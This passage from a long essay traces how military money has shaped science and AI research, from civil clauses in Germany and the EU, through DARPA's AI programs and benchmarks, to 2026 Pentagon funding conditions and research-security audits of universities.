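CERN's rule allowed scientists from India and Pakistan, or Iran and the United States, to work in the same collaborations. But it does not protect the laboratory from politics. At the end of 2023, CERN's governing council decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024. It kept restricted links with the international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, whose charter also requires peaceful use. Altmann and colleagues point out that CERN did not exclude scientists from particular countries even during the Cold War, and they think some of those now excluded may turn to military research.

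### The arguments since 2022

Scientists in Germany and Japan had promised, out of remorse, not to help their own countries wage another aggressive war. That promise did not settle whether they should help a democracy defend itself or its neighbors, which became the question after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany's federal research ministry had said in 2020 that it supported only civilian research. In 2024 the defense minister said the country had to be ready for war by 2029. The same year, an expert commission that advises the German government on research recommended reconsidering the strict separation of civilian and military work, and dissolving it where appropriate, so that each side could benefit from the other's results. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to remove obstacles to dual-use projects and to cooperation between civilian and military researchers.

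Among opponents, Scheffran says that the civilian gains from military research have been exaggerated, and that products designed for one purpose are rarely the best for another. FONAS, an association of German-speaking researchers who work on disarmament, warned in February 2025 that without civil clauses each scientist would have to make the ethical decision alone, while grants and careers increasingly favored military topics. It also expects secrecy rules to keep foreign researchers out of important fields. The German Rectors' Conference, which represents university heads, worries that governments will pay for dual-use research out of civilian budgets.

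The argument about shared results is weaker than it sounds, at least for open research, because armed forces can already read everything a civilian laboratory publishes. Removing the clause lets them commission work, choose the problems and keep some of the results secret. That may be worth doing if the threat is serious enough, but it is a different benefit from a freer exchange of knowledge, and it has the drawbacks that FONAS describes.

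Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine does not fully explain the loosening of these restrictions either. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, rules from the 1990s effectively prohibited government money for military research at civilian institutions. A minister relaxed them in 2018 to allow military research that did not support offensive weapons, and the government has since loosened them further.

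### European Union money for civilian and dual-use research

The 2021 law behind Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research program, limited the program to civil applications, and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military projects. In January 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, called in a white paper for more support for research with both civilian and military aims. The Commission complained, in Altmann and colleagues' summary, that money spent on purely civilian research was missing from military and dual-use work.

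The Commission's defense plan of March 2025, ReArm Europe/Readiness 2030, went further. It calls for the European Innovation Council, which supports new technologies as part of Horizon Europe, and a planned fund for growing technology companies to invest in dual-use technology. The plan emphasizes AI, quantum computing and cyber warfare. A scientist who accepts European money because it is civilian will therefore have to check which part of the program it comes from.

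The old separation was incomplete. Agustín Sabio-Vera, a Spanish physicist, cites press investigations that found universities working with defense companies such as Israel Aerospace Industries on EU-funded projects. In some cases, money from both Horizon Europe and the defense fund had benefited companies whose technology was reportedly in use in Gaza. Because the rule on civil applications concerns a project's purpose, a project can comply and still strengthen a partner that makes weapons.

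EU export controls cover dual-use technology even when a scientist sends it by email or publishes it abroad. Much as US rules do, they exempt basic research and knowledge in the public domain. Sabio-Vera finds the definitions too vague to give universities much certainty.

Some universities now review the partner as well as the project. Since December 2024 the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has reviewed all its international collaborations, including EU-funded ones. It reportedly stops or vetoes those with potential dual use and partners in countries with a poor record on human rights or international law. Its list of such countries includes Iran, Israel and Russia.

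## The Pentagon and the growth of AI research, 1962 to 1993

German and Japanese universities tried to keep military money out of established sciences, but artificial intelligence (AI) had barely become a field when the Pentagon began to pay for most of the research on it in the United States. For about ten years the Pentagon asked for little in return, so AI researchers had few demands to refuse. In the 1970s it began to ask for results the military could use, and in 1983 it organized its largest AI program around three military demonstrations.

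### Large grants with few conditions

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories took part. But IBM's interest soon cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of the early work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University). Their first AI program proved theorems in logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, all provided by a laboratory that the military funded.

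The Pentagon began funding AI on a larger scale in 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office. The office's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted people and computers to solve problems together. He justified AI to the Pentagon as a key to improving command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. Almost anything the laboratories proposed could be justified this way. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

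Newell recalled that his laboratory described its plans to ARPA only in general terms, and that once the grant arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with" (quoted in Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The laboratories worked on programs that solved puzzles, proved theorems, recognized patterns and interpreted English sentences. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements. NASA funded it at first because it hoped to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets, and ARPA funded it later. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had a more military goal, which was to build machines that could gather information in a hostile environment, but its robot, Shakey, still required basic research on planning, vision and language.

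ARPA chose people and laboratories more than projects. Most of the money went to MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and Roland and Shiman note that favoring a few centers can leave others short of funds and make it hard for rival ideas to be heard. The arrangement was very informal. Licklider helped his former MIT colleague Robert Fano develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Few computer scientists complained, even among those outside the favored group.

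As in postwar physics, the separation from weapons work depended on the habits of a few officials, and new managers could end it.

### The speech understanding program, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then ran the computing office, started a program to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. Its chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had written of the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who thought such a system possible.

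Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, proposed a much easier goal, a system with a vocabulary of 1,000 words that would listen to a limited number of people talking about a restricted subject in a quiet room. It had to misunderstand less than 10 percent of what they said and be working within five years. Roberts committed $3 million a year and intended to follow the program with another five years of work. Carnegie Mellon, SRI and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the main projects, along with two companies, the System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

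Most groups tried to give the computer the kinds of knowledge that people use when they listen, such as grammar, the subject of the conversation and what the speaker might be trying to say. In Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, separate modules each held one kind of knowledge and posted their guesses in a shared database, called a blackboard, where other modules could build on them. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at the same university, used statistics instead. In simplified form, their method looks for the word sequence *W* that makes this product largest, where *A* is the recorded sound:

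P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first term is the probability of hearing those sounds if the speaker said *W*. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words in that order, which a programmer can estimate by counting how often words follow one another in ordinary English. The computer does not need to understand the subject. James Baker's program, DRAGON, led to another Carnegie Mellon system, Harpy.

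At the end of the five years, Harpy and Hearsay-II performed best. Hearsay-II interpreted about 90 percent of its test sentences correctly, and Harpy may have exceeded the program's targets. The system that SRI and the System Development Corporation built together was never tested. DARPA, as the agency was called from 1972, nonetheless ended the program without starting the second five years.

Accounts differ on why DARPA cut its speech research. Roland and Shiman write that its director, George Heilmeier, did so because the research had missed its benchmarks. The National Research Council reports that nobody had decided at the start exactly how to test the systems, so researchers and managers could disagree about whether any had passed. Licklider thought the program had met its main objectives but had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device".

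Licklider's explanation is the most convincing because it is compatible with the other two. A computer that handles 1,000 words on one subject in a quiet room can meet a research target and still be useless to an officer. The advisers had chosen a reasonable scientific target, but DARPA's new managers wanted a product.

### The law, the managers and the results

Many AI researchers blamed Section 203, the 1969 law on military relevance. Roberts said it "forced us to generate considerable paperwork" and to do more development, so that he could defend the overall mix to Congress. He also said the office's submissions on AI emphasized possible impact over theory.

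The budget categories seem to support this view. In the 1960s all of the computing office's money was for basic research (6.1). By the beginning of the 1970s the split was about 60 percent basic and 40 percent applied, and by fiscal 1980 it was 42 percent basic and 58 percent applied. The larger shift came first, around the time of the law. But Roberts had become director in 1969 and was organizing AI into a formal program with its own budget line, which would have brought more scrutiny even without the law. The office was also trying to turn some of its paper studies into working systems. Some of the shift may have been only relabeling, since ARPA had approved all of its projects in the 1970 review and funding for the three leading AI laboratories hardly fell.

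Heilmeier became director in 1975, and researchers could not satisfy his demands just by rewording their proposals. He had worked in industry and then on the Pentagon's research staff, and he mocked DARPA as "NSF West" for funding basic research. Before approving a project, he wanted to know what was new about the idea, how to measure its success, and what milestones it would pass. When AI researchers told him that his job was to give good people money without asking questions, he called this irresponsible. In his view they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He cut basic research in AI and promoted a simulated Navy command center. Computer networking did well under him because its military uses were easy to show.

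Disappointing results also helped the managers who wanted change. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, wrote a very skeptical survey of the field for Britain's science funding council and was especially critical of robotics. The Pentagon then set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA moved money out of robotics, and SRI, where Shakey was built, suffered most. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, denied that Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States.

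Money was also short, so DARPA's directors had to refuse some researchers. Science for the People reported that the Pentagon's support for basic research fell by nearly half after inflation between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and DARPA's own budget fell in real terms from 1970 to 1976.

On this evidence, Section 203 changed how DARPA described and defended AI, and probably pushed some work toward applications, but Heilmeier changed what laboratories had to do to get funding. Congress replaced the law's strict test with a much weaker one in October 1970, before the speech program began and more than four years before Heilmeier took over. If the law had been the main cause, the pressure on laboratories should have eased in the early 1970s, but it grew.

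### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who had helped design DARPA's computer network, the ARPANET, took over the computing office in 1979 and wanted to restore its basic research. He thought microchips, computers with many processors and AI were ready for large advances. In October 1981 Japan announced a ten-year program to build a "Fifth Generation" of intelligent computers, which made it easier to ask Congress for more money.

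DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, supported Kahn's plan but did not think he could sell it to Congress without military applications. Kahn compared this demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. He expected good applications to follow if DARPA built up the underlying technology, while Cooper expected the technology to follow from a clear military goal, as it had in the moon landing program.

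Strategic Computing, the plan they announced in 1983, contained both ideas. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years and promised three demonstrations. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to help a pilot fly and fight, the Army a self-driving land vehicle, and the Navy a system to help manage air battles. Kahn drew the program as a pyramid, with chips at the bottom, then new computers, then AI software such as vision and speech, and military applications at the top.

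The pyramid connected university AI to the three machines without requiring most professors to work on them. A researcher could study computer vision in general, and DARPA would expect the results to reach the Army's vehicle through a contractor. Even so, the general research had military targets. A draft of May 1983 called for software that could understand 10,000 words in an office, the vocabulary Roberts had wanted in 1971, and 500 words in a place as noisy as a cockpit. It also called for programs that could identify military equipment a mile away with 90 percent accuracy. Under that draft, universities would get 25 to 30 percent of the money and industry would get most of the rest. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defense companies.

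The National Research Council's figures, which come from a 1992 study, show how the program changed federal support for AI.

| Federal money for AI research, millions of dollars | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, from the Pentagon | 32.1 | 51.0 |
| Basic research, from civilian agencies | 12.0 | 35.0 |
| Applied research, from the Pentagon | 56.5 | 178.0 |
| Applied research, from civilian agencies | 5.0 | 10.0 |
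| Total | 105.6 | 274.0 |
| Pentagon's share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Pentagon's share of the total | 84% | 84% |

Basic research grew, and civilian agencies paid for more of it, both in dollars and as a share. But applied research grew faster and the Pentagon paid for nearly all of it, so the Pentagon's share of total funding did not change. Researchers who took only civilian money for basic work had almost three times as much to compete for in 1988 as in 1984, although most of the new money in the field was for military applications. The division between basic and applied research is somewhat arbitrary, as the council notes, because DARPA budgeted Strategic Computing as an applied program even where the work was general.

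Strategic Computing did not produce the intelligent machines DARPA had promised. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones of the large demonstrations, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into a larger system. Companies had rushed to sell rule-following programs known as expert systems, but these often failed when knowledge or practice changed even slightly. The market for special computers to run AI software collapsed when cheaper workstations caught up. DARPA continued the parts of the program that were working, mostly in fast parallel computers, under the name "high performance computing".

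Defenders of the agency's AI spending point to a planning system called DART, which helped move troops and equipment for the 1991 Gulf War. A former ARPA director reportedly said that DART had justified the agency's whole investment in AI. The director had an interest in saying so, and the claim does not account for what else the money might have bought.

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but later withdrew its funding. The official who canceled the contract thought that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavorable one against the agency. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never connected its parts as planned, but they credit it with some remarkable technical successes.

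### Objections and refusals

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which computer scientists in Palo Alto started in the early 1980s out of concern about nuclear war, opposed Strategic Computing from the start. In 1984 three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued that an AI system may behave wrongly in any situation its designers did not foresee, so nobody should rely on one for decisions with devastating consequences. David Parnas soon made a similar argument about missile defense software. Suchman was still writing about the subject forty years later, as a co-author of Widder and colleagues' study of Pentagon solicitations.

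Expert systems proved brittle, which supported part of CPSR's technical argument. The group had less success with the budget, since DARPA's spending on AI more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. The pledge against Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) money did not cover Strategic Computing, although the two programs had some links. DARPA announced Strategic Computing to Congress three weeks after President Reagan's speech on missile defense. The program's plan listed missile defense as a use for automated systems, and some of the planned work on chips moved to SDI in 1984.

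Benjamin Kuipers had already made a broader refusal on his own. A conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and later a Quaker, he studied with Minsky at MIT in the 1970s and worked on "cognitive maps", a way for a robot to represent the space around it from its sensor readings. DARPA funded a year of research after his doctorate. According to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*, he then found that the only agencies interested in funding the work wanted to use it in cruise missiles. He decided never to take military money again.

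Kuipers accepts that military agencies fund some good research. He still refuses all their money because he thinks of his refusal as a public statement, and Trinity News quotes him as saying that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". A rule against all military funding is easier to follow and explain than one based on the type of research. A scientist who accepts military money only for basic research has to judge each project, and most definitions of basic research would have included Kuipers's own work on cognitive maps.

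Refusing military money changed Kuipers's choice of problems more than it limited his career. He kept studying how a computer could have common sense, but found other projects within that subject, including ways for a program to predict how a physical system will behave from incomplete knowledge. He went on to chair the computer science department at the University of Texas and supervised 37 doctoral students there and at the University of Michigan. His career shows that an AI researcher could succeed without the Pentagon, but not how many could have. His subject had civilian sponsors, and researchers who had to leave the field after refusing military money are unlikely to have been profiled in magazines.

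Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987. The Pentagon paid for most American AI research at the time, which made it difficult to work in the field there without its money, and Hinton has said that he was reluctant to take it. This was only one of his reasons. He also disliked the politics of the Reagan years, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research offered him support for basic research. The Pentagon's dominance of AI funding therefore contributed to the United States losing a leading researcher, and the methods he and his students developed in Toronto became the basis of modern AI.

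### Benchmarks as a funder's tool

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. To avoid another argument about who had passed, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Each year DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards gave every group the same task and recordings and compared the scores. Such a shared test is called a benchmark. AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory took part alongside DARPA's contractors. Everyone could see which techniques worked best and quickly adopted them.

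In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) studied how this affected natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Senior researchers remembered DARPA's earlier grants as "patient money" that came without deliverables. The community was small, its members knew one another, and they judged a new system by whether it did something no machine had done before. From the 1990s, researchers increasingly judged work by its score on a shared test.

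One interviewee gave much of the credit or blame to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. The interviewee said that DARPA had once funded wild ideas that might be breakthroughs, but that under Tether the attitude every year was "show me the metrics". Congress heard related complaints at the time. The House Science Committee's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005) covered the controversy over an apparent shift in federal support for computer science away from basic research.

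Benchmarks can change which methods researchers choose, even when the funder gives no instructions about methods. Suppose one method scores 80 percent this year and another scores 60 but could reach 95 after ten years of work. If researchers have to show progress every year, nearly all of them will choose the first. Some interviewees thought this had happened to neural networks, which received little support until about 2011 because they did poorly on the tests at first. Others said that researchers now typically aim for another 2 percent on a benchmark and that reviewers accept little else as proof of a contribution.

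Other researchers in the study strongly defended benchmarks. One said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas, and others said that measurement had forced the field to give up elegant methods that did not work. The history of neural networks partly supports this defense. In 2012 Hinton's group won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many skeptics faster than theoretical arguments could have.

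It is unclear from the interviews how much of this change DARPA caused. The researchers were recalling events from at least twenty years earlier, and some attributed the change to new methods from statistics or to the growth of the field. The number of authors at the field's main conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and a field that large could hardly have kept judging work by personal acquaintance. DARPA most likely led the field to adopt benchmarks earlier than it otherwise would have and made them matter more, because a good score helped a group keep its contract.

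The tests in speech and language are probably the clearest case in AI of a military sponsor influencing how a whole field worked, including the work of people it did not pay. The tests were usually unclassified and open to outsiders, and their subject matter was often civilian, so a researcher who asked only whether a project was secret or involved a weapon would have found nothing to object to.

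### What open science gained

The best argument for the Pentagon's early support of AI is that nobody else offered comparable support. IBM had turned away from the field, and Rockefeller's grant would have funded Project MAC for little more than a day. The National Research Council found that federal agencies supplied the vast majority of university research money in computing as a whole. DARPA's share paid for the laboratories and the graduate students who carried AI to other universities. The council was making a case for federal funding and relied partly on interviews with leaders of the laboratories that had benefited, but the lack of another large sponsor is hard to dispute. A civilian agency with the same budget might have done as well, but Congress never gave one that much money.

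Speech recognition shows how long the benefits could take. After Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker worked at IBM, which continued this research when DARPA stopped. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA contracts from 1986 helped the company improve its technology, and in 1997 it released a program that let people dictate ordinary sentences to a personal computer. The Bakers' statistical approach had been far out of step with mainstream AI at Carnegie Mellon, and the open terms of the early 1970s gave it a chance that a stricter program might not have. L. E. Baum and J. A. Eagon had developed some of the underlying mathematics at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon contractor, and published it.

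DARPA's later, more demanding style also had successes. Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*, studied outside funding at MIT from 1997 to 2008 and found that DARPA did better than the other agencies on patents, licenses and new companies. DARPA's program managers choose projects themselves, without having to follow a panel's ranking, and can revise or cancel a contract during the work. The study covers one university, and DARPA declined to provide data. The study's measures also favor marketable technology, so they are little help in judging whether DARPA's style is good for basic science.

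The internet is the most widely used result of DARPA's computing research. Kahn and Vinton Cerf published their design for connecting separate networks in 1974, and anyone could build on it. The ARPANET was less open, because computer science departments without a Defense Department contract could not connect to it until 1981, when NSF began paying for a network that would include them.

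## Defense money for university AI research today

Companies have overtaken the Pentagon as the main force in AI research, but the Pentagon is still a leading sponsor of the field in American universities. Its spending on AI has grown quickly, although estimates differ. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites research that found the "potential value" of the Pentagon's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, or 95 percent of the federal total. Widder and colleagues cite a near tripling over the same period. The larger estimate probably includes unspent money that contracts allow, and neither estimate is specific to universities.

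### What calls for basic research ask for

Professors can read the Pentagon's solicitations to learn what it wants. Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 solicitations from grants.gov, the federal government's public database of grants. They kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon, then narrowed these to the 7,187 documents in PDF format, because most of the other files contained budgets, worksheets and templates.

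There were too many documents to read closely, so the researchers used software to search the text, sort passages into 40 topics, and group calls with nearly identical titles, which usually belonged to the same program in different years. They then followed three programs that the Pentagon classes as basic research: the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), mostly for science and engineering; the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship; and the Minerva Research Initiative, for social science. They also read a selection of DARPA calls, issued between 2010 and 2023, from 101 search results for "AI".

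In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship, officials asked for "ambitious 'blue sky' research" with no specific application in mind. They also said they wanted revolutionary new military capabilities, students trained for the defense workforce, and long-term relationships between professors and the Pentagon. In the neuroscience section, they suggested that studies of brain activity could lead to devices linking soldiers with future AI agents.

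In a call to historically Black colleges and universities, the Army Research Office sought research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It listed as a possible use "remote sensing over the battlefield, e.g., in support of field artillery targeting". A physicist could respond with a proposal to study how light scatters in fog and work only on that for three years, but would have read about the artillery use before applying.

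In 1971, Stanford's professors could say that nobody had asked them about military relevance. A professor who answers one of these calls for proposals today can hardly claim not to know the work's military relevance, and a scientist who wants to refuse has more information to base that decision on.

Widder and colleagues found that applicants also influence the Pentagon, so they call the relationship "mutual enlistment". In 2013, Minerva officials revising a call changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then popular with computer scientists. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. Researchers pursued deep learning anyway, and by 2024 a MURI topic was devoted entirely to one deep learning technique.

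The Pentagon seems to have followed the field on methods, but it had more say over what the methods were for. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic included devices to help people recover from traumatic brain injury. In later years officials wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI, and they wanted the devices to connect soldiers to AI systems.

The study's main limit is that it examined solicitations, which show what the Pentagon asked for, and not proposals, awards or results. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of contracts would add to their work. A professor may win a grant with a paragraph about defense and then do the research already planned. The researchers also picked documents for what they revealed, so the study can't show how common battlefield language is in calls for basic research. Their examples do prove that a call labeled "basic" can still have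 military aims. The selection of proposals at Stanford is still better evidence that such aims affect which research gets done.

### Where published AI research ends up

Patents give some idea of how people use published research. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 computer vision papers, from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Nature published a later version of the study in 2025. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, accounts for about a third of published AI research, according to CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature*.

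A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of indicator words. Among papers that led to any patent, the share that led to at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 percent for papers of the 1990s to 79 percent for papers of the 2010s. Patents also drew on many more papers by then, so the number of papers behind surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. The pattern extended beyond a few specialized laboratories, since most papers that led to patents had led to surveillance patents at 74 percent of institutions and in 69 percent of subfields.

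The method probably overstates the connection. Patent lawyers like to list every conceivable use, and a paper cited by many patents has many chances to match an indicator word. If one patent in five contained such a word by chance, a paper cited by one patent would have a 20 percent chance of counting as a source of surveillance technology, and a paper cited by ten would have an 89 percent chance. A patent also doesn't prove that anybody built the device. The study can also miss connections, because its citation database includes only 78 percent of the real links between papers and patents.

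The team's close reading, in which six researchers went through 100 papers and 100 patents line by line, doesn't depend on indicator words. The researchers found that 90 percent of these documents dealt with data about people, and 68 percent with human bodies or body parts such as faces. Some of the papers obscured this by calling people "objects". One paper never mentioned people in its text, but the labels in its first figure included "person sitting" in tiny type. Not all such work is surveillance, since a driverless car, for example, has to detect people to avoid them.

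Kalluri and colleagues did not sort the papers by funder, so their results cannot show that military money leads to surveillance. The results do suggest that refusing military money does little to keep a researcher's work out of surveillance. Makers of surveillance systems can also use the work of a vision researcher who has a civilian grant and publishes openly. Arthur Laufer had made the same point in defending Navy grants.

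Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers in Montreal, conclude from this kind of evidence that AI researchers are "implicated subjects," Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it without controlling it or doing the harm themselves. Their reasons are that military agencies influence the field's agenda through funding, technology companies work with armies and weapons manufacturers, and researchers gain grants, high salaries and status from the competition. The two say the term describes a position and does not assign guilt.

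They advise researchers to avoid military money where possible, because even basic research brings universities and armed forces closer together. They say researchers who cannot avoid it should examine how their work serves military agendas and look for "possible ways to sabotage them through collective direct action". This last suggestion is hard to defend, because a scientist who takes a grant while planning to sabotage its purpose is deceiving the sponsor.

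The idea of implication gives researchers a reason to think about military funding, but it does not help them decide which grants to refuse, because it covers almost everyone in the field, including people who have never applied to the Pentagon. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that the answer depends on the person. Tenured professors have more influence over funding than early-career researchers, and international students may run greater risks if they protest.

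### Reasons to take the money

Many scientists think that a democracy needs capable armed forces and that helping them is legitimate work. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia start from the belief that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm. Someone who shares that belief but also thinks a country may fight off an invader could accept their whole account of how AI research reaches weapons and still want to help the armed forces. Russia's invasion of Ukraine moved opinion in this direction in Germany and Japan.

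Scientists who accept a defense grant cannot limit the use of their research to wars they approve of. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) cites autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israeli systems that generated lists of people to kill in Gaza as examples of AI used in war. Many people would support one of these uses and condemn the other, but both draw on the same open research in machine learning.

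A more practical reason to accept defense money is that professors can usually publish their results for civilians to use, because the Pentagon presumes that basic research is open. Garcia and Katirai describe computer vision for humanitarian demining, which military organizations fund and which meets the needs of people who live among landmines. They add that armies could adapt the same tools for their own operations.

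The Pentagon shares AI safety researchers' interest in why AI systems fail, because an enemy will try to make them fail and soldiers may depend on them. In a 2020 MURI call, it noted that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat deep learning. In August 2021 DARPA asked for ways to let ground vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events that their designers had not predicted. Civilian engineers need to solve much the same problems.

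### Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning

For example, in May 2022 DARPA called for proposals for a program named Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Neural networks learn from examples and handle messy data such as photographs well, but there are few guarantees about what they will do in a new situation. Symbolic programs follow explicit rules that people can read and check, but rules for recognizing a building in a photograph are very hard to write.

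Suppose a drone has to survey a road without flying over a hospital. A neural network could identify the hospital in the camera image, and a symbolic planner could apply a rule that forbids routes above it. Engineers might then be able to prove that the planner never chooses a forbidden route. The proof would hold only if the network had recognized the hospital, so they would still need to measure how often the network makes mistakes, and under what conditions. David Parnas raised a similar objection to proofs about missile defense software.

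Research of this kind could make a hospital robot or a driverless car safer, but DARPA wanted it for surveillance, logistics, planning, and command and control. Its officials said they expected it to speed up operations, reduce soldiers' mental work, and keep soldiers farther from danger. They defined trust as confidence that an autonomous system can perform a task that nobody has fully specified, and called it "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". For DARPA, then, assurance is partly a way to get the armed forces to use more autonomous machines.

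Widder and colleagues object that making machines more trustworthy helps to justify further automation of weapons. The opposing view is that armed forces will use AI anyway, and that unreliable systems will kill more people by accident. Which view is right depends largely on whether poor reliability keeps a military from using a system.

In solicitations from 2018, officials still suggested that deep learning, which needs large amounts of data, was not "physically viable" for controlling military systems. In 2021 others predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many tasks in cyber operations within ten years, although they also wrote that such methods offered few guarantees and rested on assumptions that often failed in the real world. Doubts about reliability seem to have delayed the Pentagon's interest for a few years without ending it. That favors researchers who want to make the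 systems safer, although solicitations are evidence of interest, not of what armies deployed.

The money also affects which safety problems researchers study. In the funding calls that Widder and colleagues quote, "trust" mostly means soldiers' confidence in their own machines. Researchers who are more worried about civilians on the other side, or about whether a commander should have such a system at all, would have to raise those concerns themselves.

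### The conditions in 2026

Pentagon money now comes with conditions that reach well beyond the funded project. In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties to certain foreign organizations and report by August 31. They had to assess whether sensitive research was exposed and end problematic partnerships where necessary. Their eligibility for future federal research funding was at stake.

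Congress required a blacklist of foreign institutions in Section 1286 of the defense law for fiscal 2019. The list has about 130 institutions, mostly in China and some in Russia and Iran, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Since fiscal 2026, the law has barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with any of them.

The Pentagon announced the results on October 19. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*, reports that the 30 universities took more than 80 actions to end relationships. Some of these actions were precautionary and involved organizations that were not on the list. Officials praised seven universities for going "above and beyond" and did not announce that any of the 30 would lose money. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, warned that institutions with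 weak security were "on notice" and hinted at more audits.

MIT, Berkeley, Cornell and Illinois were among the 30. Scientists at each of them had organized against a Pentagon program in the 1960s or the 1980s, but those campaigns would not have helped here, because the audits covered whole universities. A mathematician who had never applied for defense money could lose a collaboration with a Chinese colleague because other departments depended on the Pentagon. The totals do not show how many of the partnerships posed a real risk.

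The Pentagon also checks the foreign ties of individual applicants. Its reviewers look for participation in foreign talent programs, foreign funding, foreign patent applications and certain affiliations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of war updates its research security decision matrix*. Under the 2026 rules, they cannot deny funding solely because an applicant wrote a paper with a foreign scientist.

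Applying such rules takes judgment, and the Pentagon has had few people to do it. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the department's inspector general found two people overseeing 27,000 research awards. In response, the Pentagon is turning to automated screening of researchers, including with AI. David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that screens people for security clearances, called such tools extremely useful for large sets of data but said that human analysts had to judge context and intent. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. The screening particularly matters to AI safety researchers because scientists in China also publish on AI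 safety, and software could mistake ordinary cooperation with them for a security risk.

Universities had more success in a dispute over overhead, the payments that cover buildings, equipment and shared staff. Each university negotiates its rate with the government. At 55 percent, a grant with $100,000 in direct costs would bring the university about $55,000 more. In May 2025 the Pentagon announced a cap of 15 percent, which would have cut that payment to $15,000.

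Twelve universities and three academic associations sued the same month. According to *US must pay university group's legal fees* (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026), a federal judge in Boston blocked the cap in June 2025 and ruled for the universities in December. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal. In August 2026 the judge ordered it to pay more than $450,000 toward the legal fees of the Association of American Universities, because the government's position had not been "substantially justified".

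Congress also protected universities from a sudden cut. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by an association of public universities, includes two laws that do this. The defense appropriations act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep applying negotiated rates as it did in fiscal 2024. The defense authorization act forbids any change until the Pentagon has worked out a new model with universities and other research institutions, but that model must lower the rate for every institution.

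The two disputes ended differently because of the law. Congress had banned funding for work with listed institutions, so the 30 universities had little basis to object. In the overhead dispute, existing rules, a judge and Congress all supported the universities.

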